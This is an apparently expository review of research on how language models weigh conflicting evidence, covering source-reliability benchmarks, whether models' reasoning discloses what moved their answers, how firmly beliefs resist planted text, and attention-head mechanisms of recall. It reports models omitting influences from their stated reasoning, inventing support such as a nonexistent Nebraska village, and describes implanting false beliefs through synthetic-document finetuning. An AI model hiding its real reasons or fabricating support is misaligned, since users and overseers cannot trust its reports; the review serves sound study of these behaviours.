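| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 | 87.0 |

Eight models named the better source at least 98.8% of the time, but the effect of the swap on their choices ranged from 0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, which never changed its choice, to 100 for GPT-6 Sol, which always did. Failure to identify the better source can't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which a model had named the right observer in both versions, the effect was still only 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.3 for GPT-5.4.

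A model can identify the better of two sources without accurately judging how reliable either one is. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol recognised the tie in 99% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 31.7%, GPT-5.4 in 4.3% and Qwen3.8-27B in 0.3%. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both observers' exact scores correctly only 36% of the time.

Whether a model should change its choice depends on the rest of the prompt. With two cabinets, an observer who is right half the time provides no evidence, and one who is right seven times in eight shifts the odds by a factor of 7. If the cabinets start out equally likely, a careful reader follows the better observer in both versions. But the trusted record from 10:00 favours one cabinet, and binders often stay where they are. If that record makes the upper cabinet 20 times as likely as the lower, the odds for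 the upper cabinet become 140 to 1 when the better observer agrees and about 3 to 1 when the better observer disagrees, so the reader picks it both times. The observers' evidence was also weak by design, because part of the binder's label was missing.

An effect of zero is thus not always a mistake, and the benchmark sets no correct answer for these choices. The results do show that models give very different weight to information they can all identify. Some of this difference may come from settings, because the researchers ran the Qwen and InternVL models with reasoning switched off and the others on their providers' own settings. The contrast between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could therefore partly reflect reasoning.

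### Independence, event time and text order

In the independence test, two messages relayed either the same original record or two separate ones. This difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. The larger shift may not mean that GPT-5.4 used the evidence better, because a second independent report may have added little in these prompts. Both observers had the same track record, seven out of eight in half the prompts and four out of eight in the other half. If we take the records at face value, a second report from an observer no better than chance adds nothing, even if it is independent. When the observers are good, one report may already be enough to decide the choice.

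A reader who always chose the more probable cabinet would therefore show an average effect of at most 50 points, and perhaps none. GPT-5.4 exceeded that limit by enough that, even if independence had changed its choice every time the observers were good, the effect with chance-level observers would still have been at least 40 points. Claude Opus 4.7 also exceeded the limit, with 55.0 points, and it responded more to independence when the observers were at chance than when they were good, which is the reverse of what the probabilities justify.

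Despite its score of 0.7, GPT-6 Sol does respond to independence in some cases. In another set of prompts, two messengers relayed either one record or two separate ones, and the second record moved its choices by 42.3 points.

To separate event time from text order, Zhang and colleagues paired the trusted 10:00 record with a report about either 08:00 or 12:00 and varied which came first in the prompt. The question was about 14:00, so the 12:00 report was more recent than the trusted record and the 08:00 report was out of date. GPT-6 Sol almost always changed its answer with event time and ignored text order. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved 52.3 points with event time and 43.7 points towards whichever text came last, while InternVL3.5-14B's moved 39.4 points towards whichever came first. Text order affected GPT-5.4 mainly when the report was recent, moving its choices by 26.0 points, compared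 with 1.7 points when the report was out of date.

These results don't support a single ranking of models. GPT-6 Sol responds most to track records and event time, and GPT-5.4 to independence. A larger effect isn't always better, since text order should ideally have no effect and independence can have too large an effect. The differences also nearly disappeared when another trusted record resolved the conflict by giving the binder's location at 14:00, with every model in the table answering correctly at least 96% of the time.

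### Repeated messages, restated facts and a weighting rule

The same benchmark separates repetition from independent confirmation in three steps. In the first, a messenger relays a record twice instead of once. In the second, another messenger relays the same record in place of the repeat. In the third, the second messenger relays a separate record instead. The table shows the change at each step, in points towards the reported claim.

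| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +4.3 | +14.0 | +26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

A separate record had the largest effect in all seven models. This is a better result than Schuster and colleagues got with repeated tables, perhaps because these prompts state which original record each message relays. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave noticeable weight to a plain repeat. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite error and gave a message less weight when it was repeated, though hearing the same message twice is no reason to doubt it.

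Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they could make models rely more on the evidence the models identify as better. They added one of four texts to the prompts of three Qwen models, just before the final question: irrelevant structured text, a prose restatement of the facts about the sources and evidence, the same facts arranged as a ledger, or the ledger followed by a rule for weighing evidence. The rule is to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of events. It includes the sentence "Textual presentation order alone should not determine which claim is better supported." The next table gives results for the two larger models on all 500 scenarios, with the size of the order effect regardless of its direction.

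| Text added | Qwen3.5-27B: track records swapped | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: track records swapped | Qwen3.6-27B: text order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 1.7 | 65.0 | 1.4 |

Restating the facts made both models respond more to track records, and the rule had a much larger effect. Arranging the facts as a ledger made little difference to how they responded to track records. More than half of the order effect disappeared when the researchers added irrelevant text, so a smaller order effect doesn't necessarily mean the models were weighing evidence better.

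The restatement works partly through repetition and position, because it mentions the track records a second time, next to the question. The rule also changes the task by listing past reliability first among the things to consider. A model that follows it will respond more to reliability, even if it would otherwise have given reliability little weight. The rule is therefore useful to a developer, but it provides weaker evidence about how models judge sources when nobody tells them what to look for.

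The method doesn't work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point on the track-record swap whichever text was added, although the rule raised its response to separate records from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In an earlier test with 300 scenarios, the researchers appended only the observers' exact scores. The effect of the swap rose to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but stayed at 0.0 in Qwen3.8-27B. They did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the widest gap between identifying the better source and following it.

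### What models report about their own answers

Asking Llama-3.1-70B which document most influences its answer works better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on. Naphade showed the model all the documents for each of 200 GroupQA questions and asked which one would have the most impact if removed. He then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". On 26% of questions, the model named the document with the largest effect. Random guessing would succeed about one time in nine, since each question had about nine documents. The scoring is strict, because naming the second most influential document counts as a failure even if the two were almost equal.

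The written reasoning of newer models is another kind of report. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles and to reason before answering. They removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. Some of those 107 shifts may be due to chance, because the researchers averaged only three runs per prompt and a forecast can move five points at random.

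The same model disclosed planted evidence much more often. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%. A test that uses only planted evidence could overstate how much of the evidence behind an answer appears in the model's reasoning, because an ordinary article that makes a forecast slightly more likely is easier to leave out of an explanation than one that points to a surprising answer.

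Models also tend to report less to the user than they write in their reasoning. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained evidence that conflicted with the model's knowledge, but only about a third of responses pointed this out. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. Since Naphade's models usually detected contradictions when he asked them to look, the low figure seems to reflect what models mention unprompted more than what they can detect. An earlier test with planted hints, *Lie to Me* (2026), found a similar gap. Jeripity Venkata reports that models acknowledged the hints 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% in their stated output.

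Even an explanation that mentions the document may reveal little about why the model followed it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the reasoning of eight models when they gave opposite answers to the same question. In one example, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about his comets and guitar teaching both when it partly accepted the document and when it rejected it. Across 71 such pairs, the similarity of the two explanations averaged 0.784, where 1 is identical. The average was 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

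Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning displays knowledge rather than explaining the decision. The result is weaker than it looks because the two prompts in each pair gave different instructions. One presented the document as a source the user had found, and the other told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The same facts can properly lead to different answers when the task changes. The similarity score also compares general meaning, so adding "but this contradicts what I know" may barely lower it, even though those words reverse the argument. GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations differed reliably more when its answers differed, and that finding rests on 12 pairs.

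He also gives more worrying examples, in which models invent support for what a document says. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, although no such village exists. Among answers that followed a document, an automatic check flagged 15.2% of Llama's for claiming independent knowledge in this way, compared with 3.6% to 6.2% for the other seven models. About 40% of the flags were mistaken, so these rates are upper limits.

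*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a more favourable view, finding that a model's explanations help someone predict its behaviour. This is compatible with Naphade's result, because an explanation can help predict how a model will answer similar questions without identifying which of nine documents mattered most for a particular answer.

### Whether reasoning improves the use of evidence

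In GroupQA, the probabilities a model gave before and after step-by-step reasoning were closely correlated, but Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had answered. Newer studies let a model reason first and compare its answers with those it gives without reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecaster answer immediately, its answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Forecasting may leave little room for reasoning to help, though, because the prompt seldom contained the right answer to the questions the model found hardest.

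Pradhan and Goley switched reasoning on and off in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, using their workplace conversations in which one source disagrees with the rest. They gave that source either valid statistics or impossible ones. With or without reasoning, the source's influence differed by at most 0.03 between the two, on a scale where 1 means following it completely. However, a nonsensical description of the source's method removed its influence in both modes. Reasoning changed how strongly the models responded to a confident presentation, but it didn't make any of them better at discounting bad numbers.

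Reasoning made a large difference in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which measured how many observations a model treats a piece of evidence as equivalent to. Three Qwen models saw a record of coin tosses, or a summary of it, and predicted the next toss before and after seeing new results. The more weight a model gives the original record, the less the new results should change its prediction. Suppose 64 tosses come up heads 75% of the time and 16 new ones only 25%. Counting every toss equally gives an estimate of 65%. A model that treats the original 64 as if they were 17 would estimate 51%.

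When the models answered directly, they gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 observations, and a summary of the same tosses the weight of 16 to 107. After reasoning, they gave both a weight of 58 to 67, and they gave a record or summary of 16 tosses a weight of 15 or 16. Reasoning removed nearly all the influence of how the evidence was presented and brought its weight close to the correct value.

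These studies probably got different results because a model can count tosses when it reasons, and the count directly determines the right weight, whereas it can discount an impossible statistic only if its reasoning includes a check. Reasoning might also help with the track records in the binder scenarios, since the prompt gives each observer's results and the model only has to compare them. Qwen3.8-27B is the obvious model to test, because it ignored the track-record swap with reasoning off and was one of the three models that weighed tosses correctly with reasoning on. Neither study ran the swap in both modes on the same model.

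A model can write out the right consideration and still give an answer that ignores it. *CausalT5k* (2026) gave five models arguments about cause and effect that contained a flaw, such as a hidden third factor behind both events. The models pointed out the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they pointed it out and then disregarded it in their answer. Llama 3.3 70B found the flaw most often, in 91.2% of cases, but it both found the flaw and answered accordingly in only 41.7%.

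## How firmly the model holds the belief

The same passage can change one of a model's stored beliefs and leave another in place. A page that lists Monday as a museum's closing day may change a model's answer about a village museum but not about the Louvre, even if the two versions of the page differ only in the museum's name. Four properties could explain the difference.

| Property | Example | How researchers measure it |
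| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | Asked 30 times, the model answers "Tuesday" 30 times. | Probability of the answer, or agreement among repeated answers |
| Exposure in training | Thousands of pages in the training text gave Tuesday. | Counts in the training text, or the subject's popularity |
| Fit with related beliefs | The model also knows which evenings the museum stays open late. | Answers to questions about neighbouring facts |
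| Implausibility of the rival claim | The page says that the museum opens one day a year. | Distance between the claim and the true value |

These properties often occur together, but not always. A model that has read nothing about a village museum may confidently answer that it closes on Mondays, because many museums do. A model can also reject an absurd claim about a subject on which it has no stored belief.

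### Popular subjects and confirmation bias

In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested whether models hold more firmly to beliefs about popular subjects. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and gave each model one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it. The memorization ratio rose with popularity. For GPT-4, it reached about 80% on the most popular subjects, compared with 62% to 65% over all questions. Xie and colleagues suggested that confirmation bias, the preference for the passage that matches memory, grows with popularity because facts about popular subjects appear more often in training data.

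Some of this increase may be reasonable, because models may well be right more often about popular subjects. To find out whether a model keeps its stored answers too often, researchers would have to compare its memorization ratio with the accuracy of those answers at each level of popularity. Xie and colleagues reported one ratio for right and wrong answers together.

The tested model also wrote the supporting passage, which complicates the result. A model can probably write a fuller and more accurate paragraph about Paris than about an obscure town, so popularity may have improved the evidence as well as strengthened the belief. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposes that exposure in training affects the outcome when the model considers its own answer alongside the contradicting document. If that is right, popularity should protect a belief less when nothing in the prompt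 supports it.

### Susceptibility to any passage

Page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training text. Du and colleagues measured this directly in 2024, using Pythia, a family of open models with public training text. They expected a sentence such as "Harry hugged Voldemort" to have little effect on whether a model says the two are friends, because the training text is full of their rivalry. They expected a larger effect from "Susie hugged Alia", because the model has no other information about that pair.

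Their persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with a passage and without it. The susceptibility score averages this over all the passages in the test, and so measures how easily text in general moves the answers to a question:

susceptibility(question) = sum over all passages of p(passage) × persuasion(passage)

Strictly, the baseline for each persuasion score is the average of the model's answers over all the passages in the test. Its answer with no passage is only a stand-in for that average.

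Suppose the test has two equally likely passages, one giving Monday and one giving Tuesday, and these are the only possible answers.

| Museum | P(Monday) after Monday passage | P(Monday) after Tuesday passage | Average | Persuasion, Monday passage | Persuasion, Tuesday passage | Susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| Village | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.37 |

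For the famous museum, the persuasion score of the Monday passage is 0.30 × log(0.30/0.20) + 0.70 × log(0.70/0.80) = 0.028. The village museum's susceptibility is more than ten times the famous museum's. If the passage completely determined the answer, its susceptibility would be 0.69, the maximum for two evenly balanced answers.

The susceptibility score depends on the mix of passages. If every passage gave Monday as the answer and the model always repeated it, each answer would equal the average, and the score would be zero even though the passages had overridden the model's stored answer every time. The test therefore needs passages that give different answers.

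Du and colleagues measured susceptibility on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds of open question and 61 kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers also counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training text. Susceptibility tended to fall as this count rose, but the correlation was only −0.23. Facts that were common in training seldom had high scores, while rare ones had both high and low scores, so frequent exposure seems to limit how far a belief can move.

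The design may also understate the connection. Each kind of question had 600 passages, but only six mentioned any given entity. If all 600 counted equally, 99% of the score would come from passages that don't mention the entity, so it would mostly measure how much irrelevant text disturbs an answer, which isn't quite the same as openness to counter-evidence.

Frequent exposure to a rule doesn't always make a model more resistant to evidence against it. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models resisted evidence less on rules they had seen more often, although the paper notes that earlier work on training data suggests the opposite.

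### Confidence and the distance of the rival claim

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, examined confidence and implausibility together. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by different amounts, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

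Models followed the document less often the further its altered answer was from the original. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When their own answers were wrong, the two models accepted correct documents at nearly the same rate (90.3% for GPT-4o and 90.1% for Claude Opus), so a general reluctance to follow documents does not explain Claude Opus's lower rate.

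In one example, GPT-4o's stored answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave the correct dose and one that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Small errors are therefore a particular danger, since a dose 50% above the maximum can look believable. Distance from the stored answer doesn't fully explain these results, because GPT-4o rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than the 45 mg it accepted.

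Distance from the reference answer measures implausibility only if the reference answer is correct. Another printed example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating. That would require an average speed of more than 700 kilometres per hour, so almost any altered time would be at least as plausible.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer, though the effect was smaller than one might expect. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer the model gave without a document. For each rise of 10 percentage points in this probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the kind of question. Even at 4.5 points, a model fully certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one that gave its answer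 almost no probability.

Comparing a model's confidence with and without the document can improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues ranked answers from memory by probability, and separately ranked answers based on the document. They kept the answer from memory if it ranked higher in its group than the document-based answer did in its own. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept a false answer from memory over a correct document about four times as often as before.

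The probability of a single answer may also fail to show that the model's memory contains conflicting information. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) therefore measures semantic entropy, which is how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It measures the effect of a passage separately, using a "coherent persuasion score" adapted from Du and colleagues. It also calls for better measures of conflict within memory.

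### Consistency with neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still not hold it firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions (955 according to one of the paper's figures) that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. They call this interference mild, but the printed example is stronger than that, with six other AI agents all giving the same wrong name for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. Even so, a model that really knew the fact should probably resist it.

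Their explanation is that some facts stand alone in the model's memory, while others belong to a network of related knowledge. A model that knows a mathematician's career has more reason to be sure which offices he held. To measure this, Xu and colleagues ask several questions about the correct answer's neighbouring facts, such as things that must be true if it is true. Their measure is called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

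score = p(target correct) × [ p(neighbour 1 correct) × … × p(neighbour m correct) ]^(1/m)

Each p is the share of repeated attempts that gave the correct answer. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares, so a single very low share pulls it down sharply. If a model always gets the target right and gets its four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 90% and 80% of attempts, the score is 0.90. If the last share is 10% instead, the score is 0.53. As written, the formula gives zero if the model always gets any one neighbour wrong, so a badly chosen question can make a firm belief look isolated.

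The main experiment used four models and 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbours each. Among the facts that a model had answered with perfect consistency, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores to the 35% with the lowest. The misleading text came either from supposed peers or from a supposed source, such as a social media post or an academic paper. Some of it stated the wrong answer, and some gave only true facts about the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. The table shows accuracy after one item of misleading text. All groups started at 99% or more.

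| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Facts with consistent neighbours held up better by 8 to 12 points in every comparison, though they were not immune. Even the low-scoring facts did far better than those in the pilot. The gap widened as the pressure increased. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% on low-scoring facts and from 98% to 81% on high-scoring ones. Accuracy was considerably higher in both groups when one peer gave the right answer.

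Neighbour consistency probably rises with popularity, since a model trained on a lot of text about someone will have learned many related facts. The main comparison doesn't hold popularity constant, so the related facts may be a sign of a firm belief rather than its cause.

The training experiment by Xu and colleagues can't settle this either. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and trained it to give the same correct answer whatever text came before the question, including related facts and general background. Average accuracy under misleading text reached 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the training rewarded the model for keeping its answer whatever the surrounding text, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The test text always favoured a wrong answer, so the test couldn't show whether the model had become worse at accepting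 corrections. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false beliefs from correction.

### What makes a belief deep

Researchers can also study firmness by implanting a false belief and trying to dislodge it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the depth of a belief by three criteria. A model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks (generality), maintains it when questioned and challenged (robustness), and processes it internally much as it processes true statements (internal representation).

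They implanted 24 false claims, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B, choosing four levels of plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Conceivable event within the training period | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
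| Plain conflict with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

In one method, Slocum and colleagues put the claim in the prompt with a long, persuasive description of a world where it was true. They had a model write 20 versions for each claim and used the most effective. In another method, synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that assumed the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing particular facts directly in the model's parameters, but this performed poorly throughout.

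Both the prompt and the document training got the model to apply all but the least plausible claims to indirectly related tasks. A model told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, would use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Supplied evidence that flips a model's answer can therefore also change its behavior on tasks well beyond the question the evidence addresses.

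Beliefs instilled by training on documents held up better under challenge than beliefs instilled by prompting. When the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the prompted claims fell substantially, while belief in the trained ones fell only slightly. Over four turns of argument with another model, prompted models often gave up the claims, while document-trained models usually defended them. Giving a trained Qwen3-32B more time to reason made almost no difference to its belief.

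The instruction to use common sense is a harder test for the prompted model than for the trained one because it contradicts the earlier prompt. If the prompted model abandons the claim, it may just be following the newer instruction. The debate is better evidence of shallow belief, because the other model had to argue against the claim.

Even the document training worked less well when the claim was implausible. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. It's hard to say whether that model believes the law. The three criteria are useful because they separate what the model does in each situation.

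For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and label a statement true or false. Ordinary probes labelled most prompted and document-trained claims as true. In a stricter test on a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for any single pattern that could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. This test detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained events from after the training period and three of the five conceivable events within it. The researchers point out that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

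In follow-up work, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to deepen prompted beliefs by training a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 invented documents for each fact. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the trained model still gave up the beliefs when challenged over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held their belief in it more firmly.

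### The dispute over model size

Two studies reached opposite results on whether larger models are easier to sway. *ConflictBank* gave models a passage supporting their stored answer and one against it, in random order, and found that larger models gave up the stored answer more often. In the Llama 2 family, the memorization ratio fell by 5.1% from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by 6.4% from 13 to 70 billion. Naphade found that larger models tended to change their answers less when given GroupQA's contested questions and web documents.

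*ConflictBank*'s result may partly reflect its choice of questions. It tested each model on questions that model could already answer, and larger models can answer more questions about obscure subjects. If models hold such facts less firmly, a large model's test set would contain more fragile beliefs. The paper's figures also conflict, since it reports ratios above 50% for all models with a passage on each side, but ratios of 3.7% to 9.5% for Llama-2-70B in the same discussion. The order of the passages may matter more than model size in any one prompt. With the contrary passage nearest the question, the ratio was 56.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 39.0% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

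Naphade's evidence for the opposite view is weaker than his description of it. He defines plasticity as the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" when documents are added. He measured it in ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions and fitted this curve:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^(−0.097)

The curve falls by about a third, from 0.180 at 1 billion parameters to 0.119 at 70 billion, and accounts for less than half the variation between models. It is too shallow to support Naphade's conclusion that larger models need "exponentially stronger evidence" to change their answers.

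Naphade's most striking example, Llama-3.1-70B, doesn't fit the curve, because its reported plasticity of 0.0074 is one sixteenth of the predicted value. This figure is probably a net change, in which a large rise on one question cancels a large fall on another. The model's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688, a difference of 0.007, yet the model reversed 12.1% of its answers when it saw all the documents. If its average absolute change were 0.0074, the probability could have moved by an average of at most six percentage points in those reversals. The contrast with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which Naphade calls about ten times as volatile, probably has the same flaw, because that model's reported plasticity of 0.075 is close to its net change of 0.078.

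Other results on model size are also mixed. Xie and colleagues found that larger models kept their stored answers more often when a passage contained a swapped name. But on StrategyQA's reasoning questions, with one written passage supporting each side, the memorization ratio fell from 84.5% for Llama2-7B to 57.8% for Llama2-70B, and from 87.0% for Vicuna-7B to 53.1% for Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-7B's ratio stayed between 86% and 90% whether the passages favored its stored answer two to one or opposed it two to one, so its high ratio may reflect insensitivity to the balance of evidence more than a firm belief.

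The Pythia results could reconcile some of these findings. The difference in susceptibility between real and invented entities was generally wider in larger models, and the smallest model showed no significant one. Larger models may therefore be firmer about what they have learned well without being firmer in general. The average effect of size would then depend on how many familiar subjects the test contains.

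Comparing only beliefs that each model holds with equal confidence would remove part of this problem. Xu and colleagues came close to this by testing Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on facts that each model answered with perfect consistency. Facts with consistent neighbours were more robust at every size, and the advantage showed no clear trend as the models grew.

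## Whether the stored belief is lost or only overridden

When a model flips, it is natural to conclude that its belief has changed. For the museum page, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without evidence, the model answers Tuesday.
2. With a page giving Monday in the prompt, it answers Monday.
3. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the page caused the new answer.
4. The model therefore no longer believes that the museum closes on Tuesdays.

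A controlled experiment can establish the first three steps, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. A clerk reading out a timetable gives the times printed there, whether or not they believe them. The model may likewise be reporting what is written on the page while its stored answer remains available.

Any loss is temporary, because the page doesn't change the model's parameters and the model will answer "Tuesday" again in a new conversation without it. It is unclear what happens to the stored answer while the page is in the prompt.

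| Possibility | What happens to "Tuesday" | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | The model can't produce it while the page is there. | Nothing brings it back. |
| Overridden | The model could produce it but relies on Monday. | Researchers can recover Tuesday, yet the model also plans visits around a Monday closure. |
| Merely not reported | The model takes the question to be about the page. | Tuesday returns when the question asks for the model's own view. |

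When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in only 6% of cases, so its stored answers were mostly still available. DeepSeek V3 adopted it in 71%, perhaps because it could not reach its stored answers or because it followed the instruction poorly. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the model's internal computation and checking whether the stored answer returns.

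### How a model copies and recalls

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, the token's internal state, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's state separately. The model can copy an answer from the passage, using attention heads to carry it forward, or recall one by using the subject of the question to find an association in its parameters, such as the one between France and Paris.

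A single head can do both jobs. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, proved this for a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. If the prompt contains both a word to copy and a subject the model knows about, this model gives the remembered answer when

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

and copies otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered fact. Suppose C₁ is 3, C₃ is 1, and C₂ and C₄ are both 2. Copying scores 20.1 and recall 14.8, so the model copies. If more training on the fact had raised C₄ to 3, recall would score 22.2 and win. The model computes both scores either way, so the losing answer is still there when the model copies.

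Jin and colleagues (2024) had already sorted the heads of real models into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong tested this division in Gemma-2b by switching off one head at a time while the model named capital cities. The prompt contained either a single false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. The table shows how each answer's probability changed for the four heads that, when switched off, most increased copying from the false sentence.

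| Head switched off | False sentence: copied answer | False sentence: stored answer | False paragraph: copied answer | False paragraph: stored answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

All four heads helped recall when the prompt contained the false sentence, but the heads in layers 9 and 13 helped the model copy when it contained the false paragraph. A head's role therefore depends on what it receives from earlier layers, which makes it hard to change several heads at once. With the false paragraph in the prompt, intervening on the most useful head raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Intervening on three heads raised it to 0.24, but intervening on ten raised it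 only to 0.14.

They solve this by running the model twice. They use a few examples to choose heads that have a consistent effect, record those heads' outputs in the first run, and add scaled copies of them in the second. The next table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Model | No passage | Coherent false passage | False passage and instruction to answer from memory | False passage and two-run intervention |
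| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 19.8% | 83.0% |

This is strong evidence that the stored answers were still available despite the passage. The researchers chose the heads using capital cities alone, but the same heads also brought back authors, athletes' sports and company headquarters. An adjustment chosen on a few capitals can't contain the name of a novelist, so the name must have come from the model's parameters.

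The instruction to answer from memory recovered far less. These base models aren't trained to follow requests, so the instruction's failure doesn't show much about what they still know. For the same reason, DeepSeek's 71% is weak evidence of loss.

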